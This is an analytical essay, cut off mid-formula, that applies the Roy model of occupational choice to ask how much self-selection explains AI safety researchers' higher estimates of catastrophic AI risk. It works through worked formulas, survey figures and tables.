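# The Roy model of occupational choice applied to AI risk researchers

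## The Roy model and why it matters for AI risk estimates

The Roy model is an economic model of how people sort themselves into occupations. Each person chooses the occupation that would give them the most among those open to them, so the people in an occupation are not a random sample of those who could have entered it. The Cambridge economist A. D. Roy introduced the idea in 1951 using the example of hunters and fishermen, and economists have since applied it to migration, schooling and the choice between surgery and drugs after a heart attack.

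AI safety research looks like a good place to apply the Roy model. Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates than other AI researchers of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. This may be because they have studied the problem for longer, or because people who already thought the risk was high were more likely to take the job, in which case some of the gap existed before any of them did any research. Both explanations can be true, and anyone who wants to treat the field's average estimate as evidence needs some idea of how much each contributes.

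### The dispute over which way selection cuts

Forecasters commonly suspect that belief decides who joins the field. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, tried to explain why estimates like 80% doom by 2070 made him uneasy. He quotes a colleague from Samotsvety, a forecasting group, who compares the field to Christian apologetics. The colleague argues that somebody who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance can't exceed one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in a field they consider silly. The colleague's examples are neuroscientists who doubt that adding layers to a network will produce the relevant abilities, machine learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy people who expect things to be basically safe by default. When these people leave, nobody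 develops their objections properly, and a newcomer who weighs up the arguments finds the sceptical case weak.

The same colleague grants that this doesn't make the worried view wrong. Defenders of evolution also built up many ready answers to creationists, and they were right. Sempere takes the risk seriously too, and puts the probability of doom at around 10%. He also says that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates afterwards, and he suspects that much of the increase comes from social pressure. This change happens after people enter the field, but in a survey it would look the same as selection, because either one produces a high average estimate.

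Others think selection biases the sceptics' estimates as well. In one forum discussion, people tried to explain why superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a much lower risk of extinction than AI experts did. One participant accepted that maybe only people with an estimate above 1% become safety researchers. But the participant added that forecasters with estimates above 1% may already have left forecasting for safety research, which would make the estimates of those who remain too low.

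Both sides are right about the direction of the shift they describe, but the two shifts usually differ greatly in size. Let q be the entry share, the fraction of the candidate population that enters the field. The population average is q times the entrants' average plus (1 − q) times everyone else's. So if entrants average d above the population, the people who stay out average d × q/(1 − q) below it, whatever the shape of the distribution. With an entry share of 2%, a shift of 1 unit among entrants goes with an opposite shift of about 0.02 units among everyone else. The "it cuts both ways" reply therefore has much force only for a group that has lost a large share of its members to safety research. That might be true of some small circle of elite forecasters, but it is hard to believe of machine learning researchers in general.

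In the same discussion, one participant claimed that safety researchers have a reason to exaggerate the risk because their jobs and status depend on it being high. Another replied that AI developers profit when people think the risk is low, and that an argument so easily reversed explains little. The same objection applies to informal claims about selection. The claim that worried people join the field is plausible, but it leaves the size of the effect unspecified and ignores people's other reasons for taking or refusing a job. Roy's model is a way to keep track of those reasons.

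### Hunters and fishermen

Roy wanted to explain why earnings are distributed as they are. His paper, "Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings", is almost entirely verbal. Taber (2015), in *The Roy Model*, retells it with a village that has two occupations. A fisherman earns the price of fish times the number of fish he catches, and a hunter earns the price of rabbits times the number of rabbits he catches. Everyone knows how much they would catch in either job and picks the one that pays them more. The question is whether the best hunters hunt and the best fishermen fish.

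The best hunters do not necessarily become hunters. Suppose there are three villagers, and every fish and every rabbit sells for one coin. Anna could catch 100 fish or 60 rabbits, Ben 30 fish or 50 rabbits, and Carl 20 fish or 45 rabbits. Anna fishes while Ben and Carl hunt, even though Anna is the best hunter in the village. She has an absolute advantage in both jobs because she outdoes the other two at each. Her comparative advantage is in fishing, where her lead is largest, since her ratio of fish to rabbits is far higher than theirs. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, stresses that comparative advantage alone determines which job each person takes. Absolute advantage then determines how much they earn in that job.

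In this toy village, the working hunters catch 47.5 rabbits on average, while the whole village would average about 52 if everybody hunted, so hunting has drawn people who are below average at it. The raw pay gap is also misleading. Ben would drop from 50 coins to 30 by taking up fishing, although comparing Anna's 100 coins with the hunters' average of 47.5 might suggest that he would roughly double his income. *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* (Hotz, 2011) presents this as the error Roy set out to correct, since economists had tended to read the difference in average earnings between two occupations as what a person would gain or lose by switching.

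Who chooses each job depends on how much skill varies in each and how the two skills are correlated. Taber considers a village in which everyone catches the same number of rabbits. Hunting then pays everyone the same, so the good fishermen fish and those who would earn less by fishing hunt. If the two skills are instead perfectly correlated and fishing skill varies more, the best hunters choose fishing, as Anna does. If the skills are negatively correlated, so that good hunters are bad fishermen, the best hunters hunt and the best fishermen fish.

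For the same reason, an engineer who would make an excellent safety researcher might never become one. If she is 20% better than her peers at safety work but three times as good as them at training large models, and she chooses by pay alone, she will train models regardless of her views about AI risk.

### Borjas's formulas

Borjas, in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987), turned the story into equations in order to ask whether migrants to the United States come from the top or the bottom of the skill distribution at home. The algebra works for any pair of sectors. Call the old sector 0 and the new one 1, and suppose that a person's log pay in each would be

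w₀ = μ₀ + ε₀ and w₁ = μ₁ + ε₁.

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average log pay that the whole population would get in each sector, and ε₀ and ε₁ are an individual's deviations from those averages, which represent their skill at each kind of work as the market values it. Both skills are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and ρ is the correlation between them. The cost of moving, π, is the same share of old pay for everyone. A person moves if w₁ − w₀ exceeds π.

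Only the difference in skill, v = ε₁ − ε₀, varies from person to person in that comparison, so people move when v is large enough. Its standard deviation is

σᵥ = √(σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁).

Suppose a fraction q of the population moves. Measured in its own standard deviations, v averages λ(q) among the movers, where λ(q) is the average of a standard normal variable among its top fraction q. This number is the selection intensity. It is about 0.80 when half the population moves, 1.75 when a tenth does and 2.67 when one person in a hundred does. What remains is to ask how much each skill rises, on average, as v rises. For normal variables that relation is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, and Hotz works through it step by step. The results are:

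Movers' average old-sector skill = (σ₀σ₁/σᵥ)(ρ − σ₀/σ₁)λ

Movers' average new-sector skill = (σ₀σ₁/σᵥ)(σ₁/σ₀ − ρ)λ

Zero in either line means the population average. The factor in front and λ are always positive (so long as some people stay), so the signs depend only on the brackets, which contain just the ratio of the two spreads and the correlation. Average pay and the cost of moving affect how many people move, so they can enlarge or shrink the selection but can't reverse it.

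Now take an old sector with widely spread pay, σ₀ = 1, a new sector with compressed pay, σ₁ = 0.5, and a correlation of 0.6 between the skills. Then σᵥ = √(1 + 0.25 − 0.6) ≈ 0.81. Movers average about −0.87λ on old-sector skill and −0.06λ on new-sector skill. If a tenth of the population moves, that makes −1.52 and −0.11 in log pay. The typical mover would have earned around 22% of the typical wage in the old sector, and earns around 90% of what the typical person would get in the new one. (A standard deviation of 1 in log pay is very wide, wider than anyone should expect within a single profession, so the signs are more instructive than the sizes.)

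Small changes to the inputs give quite different pictures:

| σ₀ | σ₁ | ρ | Movers' old-sector skill | Movers' new-sector skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.87λ | −0.06λ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.87λ | +0.05λ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06λ | +0.87λ |

Borjas calls the top row negative selection, the middle row refugee sorting, and the bottom row positive selection, or "brain drain". In refugee sorting, people who did badly under the old arrangements turn out to be above average under the new ones. A fourth pattern, in which movers are above average in the sector they leave and below average in the one they join, would need a correlation greater than 1, which is impossible. Equivalently, as Autor notes, at least one of the two sectors must end up with people who are better than average at its work.

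Between the top two rows, lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 barely changes old-sector skill, but it changes the sign for new-sector skill because the second bracket is zero at ρ = 0.5. Whether the new sector attracts people who are good at its own work can therefore depend on the value of this correlation, which nobody has measured.

Suppose pay differs less between average and outstanding researchers in safety research than in the rest of the AI industry. If people chose jobs on pay alone, safety research would then draw mainly people who earn little elsewhere, because a flatter pay scale protects weak earners and costs strong ones a lot. Few people who know the field would recognise this description, but it is a useful baseline because it shows how strongly something other than pay must attract strong earners if they join anyway.

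### Adding purpose to pay

The extended Roy model lets people weigh things besides pay, such as whether they think the work is worth doing. Heckman (2021) calls this version "generalized" in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* and writes the net benefit of a move as Y₁ − Y₀ − C, where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes in the two sectors and C is a cost that differs between people. When C is zero, this reduces to the plain Roy model. C needn't be money, and it can be negative. For example, a person who would gladly give up half their salary to work on something they consider urgent has a large negative cost of moving into that work.

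Adding a purpose term to each person's comparison in the top row of the table raises the standard deviation of the overall comparison from 0.81 to 1.28. The term has a standard deviation of 1 in log pay and no correlation with either skill, and people with more of it are more willing to move. Movers' average old-sector skill changes from −0.87λ to −0.54λ. They average −0.04λ on new-sector skill and +0.78λ on purpose, which is now the trait on which they differ most from everyone else. The selection of weak earners shrinks by more than a third, even though strong earners are no keener on the work than weak ones.

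If higher earners are keener to move, the pattern can reverse. With these figures, movers would come from the upper half of the old sector once the correlation between purpose and old-sector skill exceeded 0.7, or 0.35 if the spread of purpose were doubled. Borjas noted the same possibility in a footnote. His conditions still hold when moving costs differ between people, as long as costs and earnings are not too strongly related, and the differences hardly matter if costs vary much less than incomes. Those assumptions may have been reasonable for Mexican migrants in the 1970s, but they seem unlikely to hold for a field that people often enter because they believe it might prevent human extinction.

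In the plain model, a person's view of AI risk doesn't affect their choice of work, and the field's average risk estimate could shift only if beliefs happened to correlate with skills. In the extended model, the risk estimate affects entry directly because it is part of what makes the work seem worth doing. Other traits matter too. Someone can think catastrophe likely but have no talent for the research, or be talented and worried but unwilling to leave a job that pays five times as much. A person who gives a 3% chance of catastrophe may join because they find that chance intolerable when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. A full account needs at least four traits (risk estimate, comparative advantage, concern for the long-term future, and outside pay) and the correlations among them.

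Probabilities have to be transformed before they can go into formulas like these. Normal distributions have no upper or lower limit, whereas probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and many risk estimates cluster near 0. The usual solution is to convert probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An estimate of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes about −2.2, 5% about −2.9 and 1% about −4.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises an estimate from 1% to 2.7%, from 5% to 12.5%, or from 50% to 73%.

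The choice of scale affects averages a lot. If one person answers 1% and another answers 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%. The ordinary average mostly reflects the higher number. The difference between 0.1% and 1% is a serious disagreement that barely changes an ordinary average but has a large effect on the log-odds average. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no log-odds, so whoever computes the average has to decide how to handle them.

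### What a single survey can establish

If someone collected good data on each AI researcher's job and earnings, could they infer the correlation between the skills?

If skills are normally distributed, a researcher can solve for the covariance between people's skills in two occupations without ever seeing the same person do both jobs. French and Taber (2010), in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market*, count the equations. One cross-section (data on many people at a single moment) gives seven, from the share of people in each occupation and the average, variance and skewness of log pay within each. There are five unknowns: two means, two variances and the covariance.

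This no longer holds without the assumption of normality. Honoré and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, proved that for general skill distributions a single cross-section of earnings cannot identify the model, which then has, in their words, "no empirical content". French and Taber explain that the analyst wants the joint distribution of two skills but observes only what hunters earn from hunting and what fishermen earn from fishing. The data don't show what a fisherman would have caught with traps. One of the theorems shows that, whatever the true correlation between the skills, some model with independent skills fits the same data equally well. The data would therefore not distinguish the middle and top rows of the table above.

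Identification is even harder in the extended model. Heckman (2023), in *Note on Identification*, points out that the argument for recovering the covariance under normality no longer works once choices also depend on a cost that the analyst can't observe. Purpose is such a cost (a negative one), so even assuming normal distributions doesn't let us infer the skill correlation among AI researchers this way.

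It helps to have something that changes the appeal of one occupation but not the other. If the price of rabbits falls in the village and some hunters switch to fishing, their catches show how well hunters of that kind can fish. Honoré and Heckman showed that enough price variation across markets restores the model's empirical content. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a jump in what companies pay for work on more capable models. Unfortunately, such a jump is likely to coincide with rapid progress in AI, which might itself change people's risk estimates.

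Risk estimates have one big advantage over wages because anyone can give one, whatever their job, while a wage exists only in the job a person holds. A survey can therefore directly measure the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. The missing quantity is the estimate a safety researcher would give today if they had never joined the field. A survey taken at one moment can't separate that estimate from the effect of several years spent reading about AI catastrophe among colleagues who worry about it. Separating them would require questioning people before they choose a career, then following both those who enter the field and those who don't.

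### Who counts as a researcher and who as a candidate

All of these quantities depend on who is in the population. Here, an AI safety researcher is someone whose main paid work is research meant to keep AI systems from causing a catastrophe, whether a company, university, government institute or non-profit pays them. This definition excludes campaigners and grant-makers. It also excludes engineers who make products more reliable without aiming to prevent a catastrophe, though the line between them and safety researchers is blurry.

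A candidate is anyone with the training to do such work, including those who already do it. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a workable test, which required participants to have either graduate-level coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience with it. The survey then distinguished safety researchers from AI researchers and AI engineers. The test misses some people, such as philosophers and mathematicians who do theoretical safety work without either qualification.

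How strong selection on belief appears depends on the pool of candidates with whom entrants are compared. If the pool is everyone who has applied to a safety training programme, a large share will enter, and the entrants will look much like the rest. Selection will seem weak because most of it happened earlier, when unworried people didn't apply. If the pool is all machine learning graduates, the entry share is lower and the comparison includes that earlier sorting. Any claim that selection in this field is large or small should therefore specify the pool.

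No published study appears to have fitted a Roy model to AI safety researchers, so estimates of the size of the selection effect have to rely on assumed weights and correlations. Separate evidence on beliefs, pay and career moves can then support or undermine those assumptions.

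## How far the average risk estimate moves when several traits decide entry

Someone thinking of becoming a safety researcher has to set the pay they would lose against the good they expect to do. Let p be their risk estimate, V the money value they put on avoiding a catastrophe, m the share of the risk they expect their own career to remove, and S the pay they would give up over that career. They enter if

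p × V × m > S.

The person expects to lower the probability of catastrophe by p × m, and V converts that reduction into money. V stands for long-term concern, and S rises with outside pay. The variable m matches comparative advantage less closely, because a person can be very good at the work and still doubt that it will help.

Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 10%, thinks her career would remove a millionth of it, and would give up $1 million in pay. Her work would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, so she enters only if avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than $10 trillion to her. That is about $1,250 for each person now alive, and plenty of people would pay that much to save a stranger. An engineer with the same beliefs who counted only her own survival, and valued it at $10 million, would see an expected benefit of one dollar.

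This is a version of the extended Roy model. Böhm and von Gaudecker (2021), in *The Performance of Recent Methods for Estimating Skill Prices in Panel Data*, write the utility of a job as log pay plus a non-pay value that varies between workers. If the non-pay value is proportional to p × V × m, and S is the log of the ratio of outside pay to safety pay, their setup gives the same inequality, with the sacrifice measured in proportions instead of dollars. Data on jobs and pay can't identify the model, so the weights below are assumptions, used to find out which weights matter.

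### Why some traits sort people more than others

Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

ln p + ln V + ln m − ln S > 0.

The left side is the entry index. Every coefficient is 1 or −1, so doubling the risk estimate has the same effect as doubling concern or halving the pay given up. But the traits can still differ greatly in how strongly they sort people, because a trait that hardly varies can't separate those who enter from those who don't. If every candidate cared equally about the future, concern would still be essential to each decision, but it wouldn't explain why some candidates enter and others don't.

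Suppose the four traits are independent and their logs have standard deviations of 1.5 for p, 3 for V, 1 for m and 0.7 for S. The variances add up to 12.74, so the index has a standard deviation of 3.57. Each trait's correlation with the index is its own standard deviation divided by that number:

| Trait | SD of its log | One SD multiplies it by | Correlation with the entry index |
|---|---|---|---|
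| Risk estimate (p) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.42 |
| Value on avoiding catastrophe (V) | 3 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Effect of own work (m) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.28 |
| Pay given up (S) | 0.7 | 2 | −0.20 |

Survey answers support a figure near 1.5 for the risk estimate. The other three figures are guesses, although a large V seems reasonable when one person counts only themselves and another counts everyone who might ever live. That guess matters a lot, because belief's correlation with the index would rise from 0.42 to 0.78 if concern didn't vary at all.

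Log S is defined only if S is positive. For people whose best safety offer pays at least as much as their best offer elsewhere, S is zero or negative, and any positive p, V and m satisfy the condition. In this group, someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would take the job as readily as someone who gives 50%, so belief does not filter entry. If half of all entrants belonged to this group, and their average beliefs matched those of other candidates, the field's average would shift half as much as it would with the other entrants alone.

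When S is negative for many people, though, more people will want safety jobs than there are openings, and employers will decide who gets in. If employers prefer applicants who take catastrophe seriously, belief will again carry weight in the index. The Roy model leaves out employers' hiring choices. One can read the weights as a blend of candidates' and employers' preferences, but then they don't describe either group's preferences alone.

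### The formula for the mean shift

The general result needs only one assumption about the shape of the data, which is that the traits are jointly normal. Measure each trait in standard deviations from its population average and sign it so that more of it favours entry. Outside pay therefore becomes "low outside pay". Call the traits z₁ to z₄, with z₁ as the risk estimate in log-odds, and let the entry index be

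I = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄.

In the example above, the weights are the standard deviations of the logs. People enter if I exceeds a threshold, and the threshold fixes the entry share q.

The covariance between the risk estimate and the index is

w₁ + w₂ρ₁₂ + w₃ρ₁₃ + w₄ρ₁₄,

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation between traits 1 and 2, and so on. The first term is direct selection, which comes from the effect of belief on the decision. The other three are indirect selection, which comes from traits that tend to go along with belief. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the index gives r, the correlation between the risk estimate and the index.

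For jointly normal variables, Heckman splits one variable into a multiple of the other plus a remainder that is independent of it. Here that means z₁ equals r times the standardised index, plus noise that has nothing to do with entry. Among entrants the standardised index averages λ(q), the selection intensity, and the noise still averages zero. So

shift in the average risk estimate, in SDs = r × λ(q).

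In matrix form, let w be the column of weights and R the table of correlations among the traits. The shifts of all the traits are then

Δ = λ(q) × Rw / √(wᵀRw).

The numerator Rw contains each trait's covariance with the index, and the square root is the standard deviation of the index. Borjas's formulas are the special case with two skills and weights of opposite sign.

For the four log traits in the table, with 1% of candidates entering, λ is 2.67 and the mean log risk estimate rises by 1.12 SD. The typical entrant would have a risk estimate about 5 times that of the typical candidate, and would value avoiding catastrophe about 800 times as highly. Members of a field selected this way would therefore differ from other candidates mainly in how much they value avoiding catastrophe, though outsiders would probably notice their beliefs about risk first, because surveys measure those.

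### What a standard deviation is worth

Turning the shift into a probability requires the middle and the spread of the candidates' estimates. The best available numbers come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016.

The median risk estimate in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which put the same question to language models, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. On the log-odds scale, 70% is 3.79 above 5%. If the answers are normally distributed on that scale, the 95th percentile is 1.645 SD above the median, so the upper half of the answers implies an SD of about 2.3. As a rough check, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least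 a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If the wording that produced 38% also had a median of 5%, the SD is about 2.4. The SD of 2 used below is therefore a little low for this survey.

AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 26% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 25%, which implies a log-odds SD of about 1.7.

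If log-odds are normally distributed with a median probability of 10% and an SD of 1.7, the mean probability is 18.2%. This almost exactly matches the reported mean, which supports the estimate because the mean wasn't used to choose the SD. The fit is slightly worse for 2023, when an SD of 2.3 gives a mean of 15.4% against the actual 16.2%. Answers of exactly 0% still can't be placed on the log-odds scale, and in 2023 they made up roughly 5% of the total or more. This matters little here because someone who is certain that nothing will go wrong never enters while S is positive, and because the median doesn't depend on how far below it those answers lie.

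### Five worked cases

The cases below assume that 1% of candidates enter and that all traits that affect entry have equal weight. The two right-hand columns show the entrants' average log-odds converted back to a probability, which is usually close to their median estimate.

| What decides entry | Correlation of belief with the index | Shift in SDs | Starting from 5% (SD 2) | Starting from 10% (SD 1.7) |
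|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief alone | 1 | 2.67 | 92% | 91% |
| Four independent traits | 0.50 | 1.33 | 43% | 52% |
| Four traits, all correlations 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.69 | 61% | 66% |
| Three independent traits; belief has no weight but correlates 0.3 with each | 0.52 | 1.39 | 46% | 54% |
| Four traits; belief correlates −0.3 with comparative advantage only | 0.38 | 1.01 | 28% | 38% |

Belief alone does not determine who becomes a safety researcher, though the informal argument about selection is usually based on belief alone. If it did, then under the model, with a 5% median and an SD of 2, the threshold would be 85%, and every safety researcher would have to think catastrophe at least that likely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and considers even that number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý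 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Adding three independent traits halves the shift in the average risk estimate. The index has a standard deviation of 2, because belief and the three other traits each contribute a variance of 1. In general, when entry depends on k independent traits with equal weights, the average of each trait shifts by λ/√k. A person with a middling risk estimate can now enter the field by caring a great deal or by being unusually well suited to the work.

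Small positive correlations between the traits undo part of this dilution, because selecting for concern and talent then also selects somewhat for belief. If every pair of traits correlates at 0.2, the covariance between belief and the index rises from 1 to 1.6, while the standard deviation of the index rises only from 2 to 2.53. With the lower starting point, this raises the entrants' average risk estimate from 43% to 61%.

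The field's average risk estimate can shift by 1.39 SD even when belief has no effect on anyone's decision to enter. That is slightly more than it shifts when belief is one of four independent traits with equal weights. This can happen if people enter because they care about the future, suit the work and have little to lose in pay, and such people also tend to give higher risk estimates. Changing everyone's estimate by the same amount would not change who enters, even though an observer would naturally conclude that worry drew people in. We therefore can't tell from the size of the gap between the field and everyone else whether belief affects entry.

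If the people best suited to safety work tend to be less worried about AI risk, selecting for suitability lowers the average risk estimate, while selecting for belief raises it. Suitability and belief might be negatively correlated because the same technical knowledge makes people both better at the work and more optimistic. A correlation of −0.3 reduces the shift in the average from 1.33 SD to 1.01 SD.

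The shift becomes negative only if negative indirect selection outweighs direct selection. With equal weights, this requires belief's correlations with the other three traits to add up to less than −1. A correlation with one trait isn't enough, because no correlation is below −1. Three correlations of −0.4 would be enough, and would shift the average by −0.42 SD, from 5% to about 2%. If a trait has more weight, a weaker negative correlation is enough. In the example with log traits, concern has twice the weight of belief, so a correlation below −0.5 between them would make the shift negative if the other traits stayed independent. There is no obvious reason to expect correlations that negative, and it would be strange to find that safety researchers were less worried than other AI researchers. Negative correlations are much more likely to shrink the shift than to reverse it.

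### Working backwards from the field's median

If we know the medians of the field and of the candidates, we can also use the formula to calculate how strongly belief would have to correlate with the entry index for selection to explain the whole gap between them.

An early 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk found a median estimate of 25%. The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100, so the figure is at best a stand-in for safety researchers' estimates of AI risk. On the log-odds scale, 25% is 1.85 above 5%, which is 0.92 SD if the SD is 2. Dividing 0.92 by 2.67 gives a correlation of about 0.35.

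The newer baseline makes the required correlation smaller:

| Candidates' median | Log-odds SD | Gap to a field median of 25%, in SDs | Implied correlation at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The row with a median of 10% and an SD of 1.7 is probably the best of these, since both numbers come from the same recent survey. But it compares answers given in December 2024 with answers given more than a year later. The researchers' median had doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and if it kept rising, the gap in early 2026 was smaller than the table assumes. With a median of 15% and the same SD, the implied correlation would be only 0.14. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts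 drew its invitations. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the median.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. Its square is about 0.06, so belief would account for about 6% of the variation in whatever decides entry, and even a correlation of 0.35 would account for only 12%. If people joined the field mainly because of their beliefs about AI risk, the correlation would be far higher and the field would be far more worried. But when only one candidate in a hundred enters, even a correlation that would be hard to see in a scatter plot can explain the entire gap, so a weak correlation doesn't show that selection is negligible.

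The inversion assumes that the work itself doesn't change people's beliefs, which may not hold. If half of the gap arose after people entered, because of evidence or colleagues, the implied correlation would also halve, to about 0.17 with the older baseline and 0.12 with the newer one. Given the other assumptions, the numbers in the table are therefore upper bounds, unless doing safety research tends to make people less worried.

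All five worked cases have a higher correlation than any row of this table, so with equal weights they all predict an average risk estimate above 25%. Belief may have less weight than the other traits. In the example with log traits, belief's correlation would fall to between 0.24 and 0.35 if the other three traits had a combined log SD of roughly 4 to 6, instead of the assumed 3.2. That is possible, given how widely concern might vary, but the shape of the model might also explain the mismatch.

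### When higher estimates stop adding pull

The worked cases measure belief in log-odds, but the entry condition uses ln p. The two are nearly equal when p is small, but as p approaches 1, log-odds grow without limit while ln p rises only to 0. Going from 50% to 99% adds 4.6 to a person's log-odds but less than 0.7 to ln p, because a certain catastrophe is only twice as likely as one with a 50% chance. Someone who already puts the chance at 50% therefore has most of the motive to enter that belief in the risk can provide.

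With four independent traits of equal spread and a starting risk estimate of 5%, replacing log-odds with ln p in the index reduces the shift from 1.33 SD to 1.07 SD and the entrants' average from 43% to 31%. The lower figures come from a numerical calculation, because ln p isn't normally distributed and the formula is no longer exact.

The pull may even decline at high estimates, because a person who thinks we are almost certainly doomed will usually also think that one more researcher won't change much. The entry condition leaves this out by treating m, the share of the risk that one person can remove, as unrelated to p. It's fairly clear that m matters in its own right, since SMARTmania reports that Nanda also told his interviewers he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. His attitude may not be typical, though, because the interviewers found participants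 through their own contacts, and many of them worked on safety teams.

In a simple model, a career lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same small amount whatever the starting probability, p. The drop in probability is then proportional to p(1 − p). It is largest at 50% and symmetric around that point, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% has no more reason to join than someone who puts it at 1%.

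| How belief enters the index | Entrants' average, starting from 5% (SD 2) | Entrants' average, starting from 10% (SD 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 43% | 52% |
| ln p | 31% | 39% |
| ln p(1 − p) | 21% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, each of the other three traits has the same SD as ln p, about 1.75 for the older baseline and 1.4 for the newer one. With p(1 − p), four independent traits give an average close to the 25% that had looked too low for any of the worked cases. Belief has its full coefficient in the index here, so a modest gap might show only that very high estimates put people off about as much as very low ones, not that people ignore the risk when they choose a job. The survey medians can't distinguish this explanation from one in which belief has little weight.

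### Gates and long tails

In a linear index, enough concern can offset any shortage of talent or belief, but real careers tend to have minimum requirements as well. Suppose that only 2% of candidates care enough about the long-term future to consider the work, that concern is unrelated to belief, and that the half of this group with the higher risk estimates joins. The entry share is still 1%. Belief alone determines who in this group joins, but the shift is only λ(0.5) = 0.80 SD because the concern requirement removed 98% of candidates regardless of their beliefs. The field's average risk estimate is then 21% with the older baseline and 30% with the newer one, compared with 92% and 91% when belief alone selects 1% of candidates.

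A long tail in one of the traits has a similar effect. Autor notes that the average of a truncated normal distribution gets closer to the truncation point as that point rises, because the normal has thin tails. At q = 1% the threshold is 2.33 SD and entrants average 2.67, so most entrants only just cleared it and needed to be above average on several traits. If concern for the future has a long tail, with a few people who weigh the future thousands of times more heavily than the rest, those few will clear the threshold almost whatever they believe. They could fill most of a small field, and the field's average risk estimate would then barely differ from everyone else's, even though belief has the same coefficient as before.

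In survey data, the upper half of the distribution of risk estimates fits a normal curve reasonably well. There is very little evidence on whether concern and m are normally distributed, and the shape of the tail matters most for concern.

### The choice of candidate pool

The remaining assumption is the entry share, q, which depends on the candidate pool. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, which Portfolio lists. If 200 of those people did safety research, q would be 1%. A broader definition of safety research might make q several times larger, while including every machine learning graduate in the pool would make it far smaller.

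| Entry share | λ(q) | Average with four independent traits, from 5% (SD 2) | Correlation implied by a field median of 25%, from 5% (SD 2) | The same, from 10% (SD 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 23% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 43% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |

A hundredfold change in q changes λ by less than a factor of two, so a rough estimate of the entry share is good enough for many purposes. The predicted averages are more sensitive. With four independent traits, raising q from 1% to only 10% lowers the average from 43% to 23%. Because the gap between the two medians is taken from the surveys, a more selective threshold, which raises λ, implies a lower correlation.

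The choice of pool also changes the baseline, which can matter more than q. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk gave a median answer in the 40–60% range to almost the same question before the event began. That audience was self-selected, chose from ranges instead of writing in a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers whose median was 5%. Few people would use it as the candidate pool, but anyone who did would find a field median of 25% below the pool's and infer that selection into safety research favours people who are less worried. That inference would be misleading because most of the sorting on belief had already happened when people chose to attend, as it has among applicants to a safety training programme.

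## What the model predicts about differences within the field and changes in pay

The gap between safety researchers' average risk estimate and everyone else's can't show whether belief brought them into the field. Patterns within the field are more informative. If people enter when the sum of several traits passes a threshold, someone who is weak on one trait must be strong on the others, so traits that are unrelated among candidates become negatively correlated among researchers. The model also predicts that a change in pay will change the mix of beliefs in the field, even if nobody revises their opinion of AI.

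### Berkson's paradox

Statisticians call the first effect Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* illustrates it with a university that admits students who are good at academic work, good at sport, or both. The two abilities are negatively correlated among admitted students, even if they are unrelated among applicants, because the university rejects applicants who are poor at both.

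If four independent traits have equal weights and 1% of candidates enter, an entrant's traits must add up to at least 4.65 SD. A candidate with a median risk estimate must therefore average at least 1.55 SD on the other three traits, while one whose estimate is 2 SD above the median needs only 0.88. Many entrants exceed the minimum, so the averages are 1.73 SD for researchers with a median estimate and 1.13 SD for those 2 SD above it. The less worried researchers therefore tend to care more about the long-term future, suit the work better and have less to lose in pay than the more worried ones. Both groups are still, on average, well above the typical candidate on all three traits.

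The size of the effect follows from the same split of each trait into index and noise that gave the mean shift. Selection shrinks the variance of the index and leaves the noise alone. If x is the entry threshold in SDs of the index, the variance of the index falls by the proportion

κ = λ(λ − x),

and the covariance between traits i and j among entrants is

ρᵢⱼ − κrᵢrⱼ,

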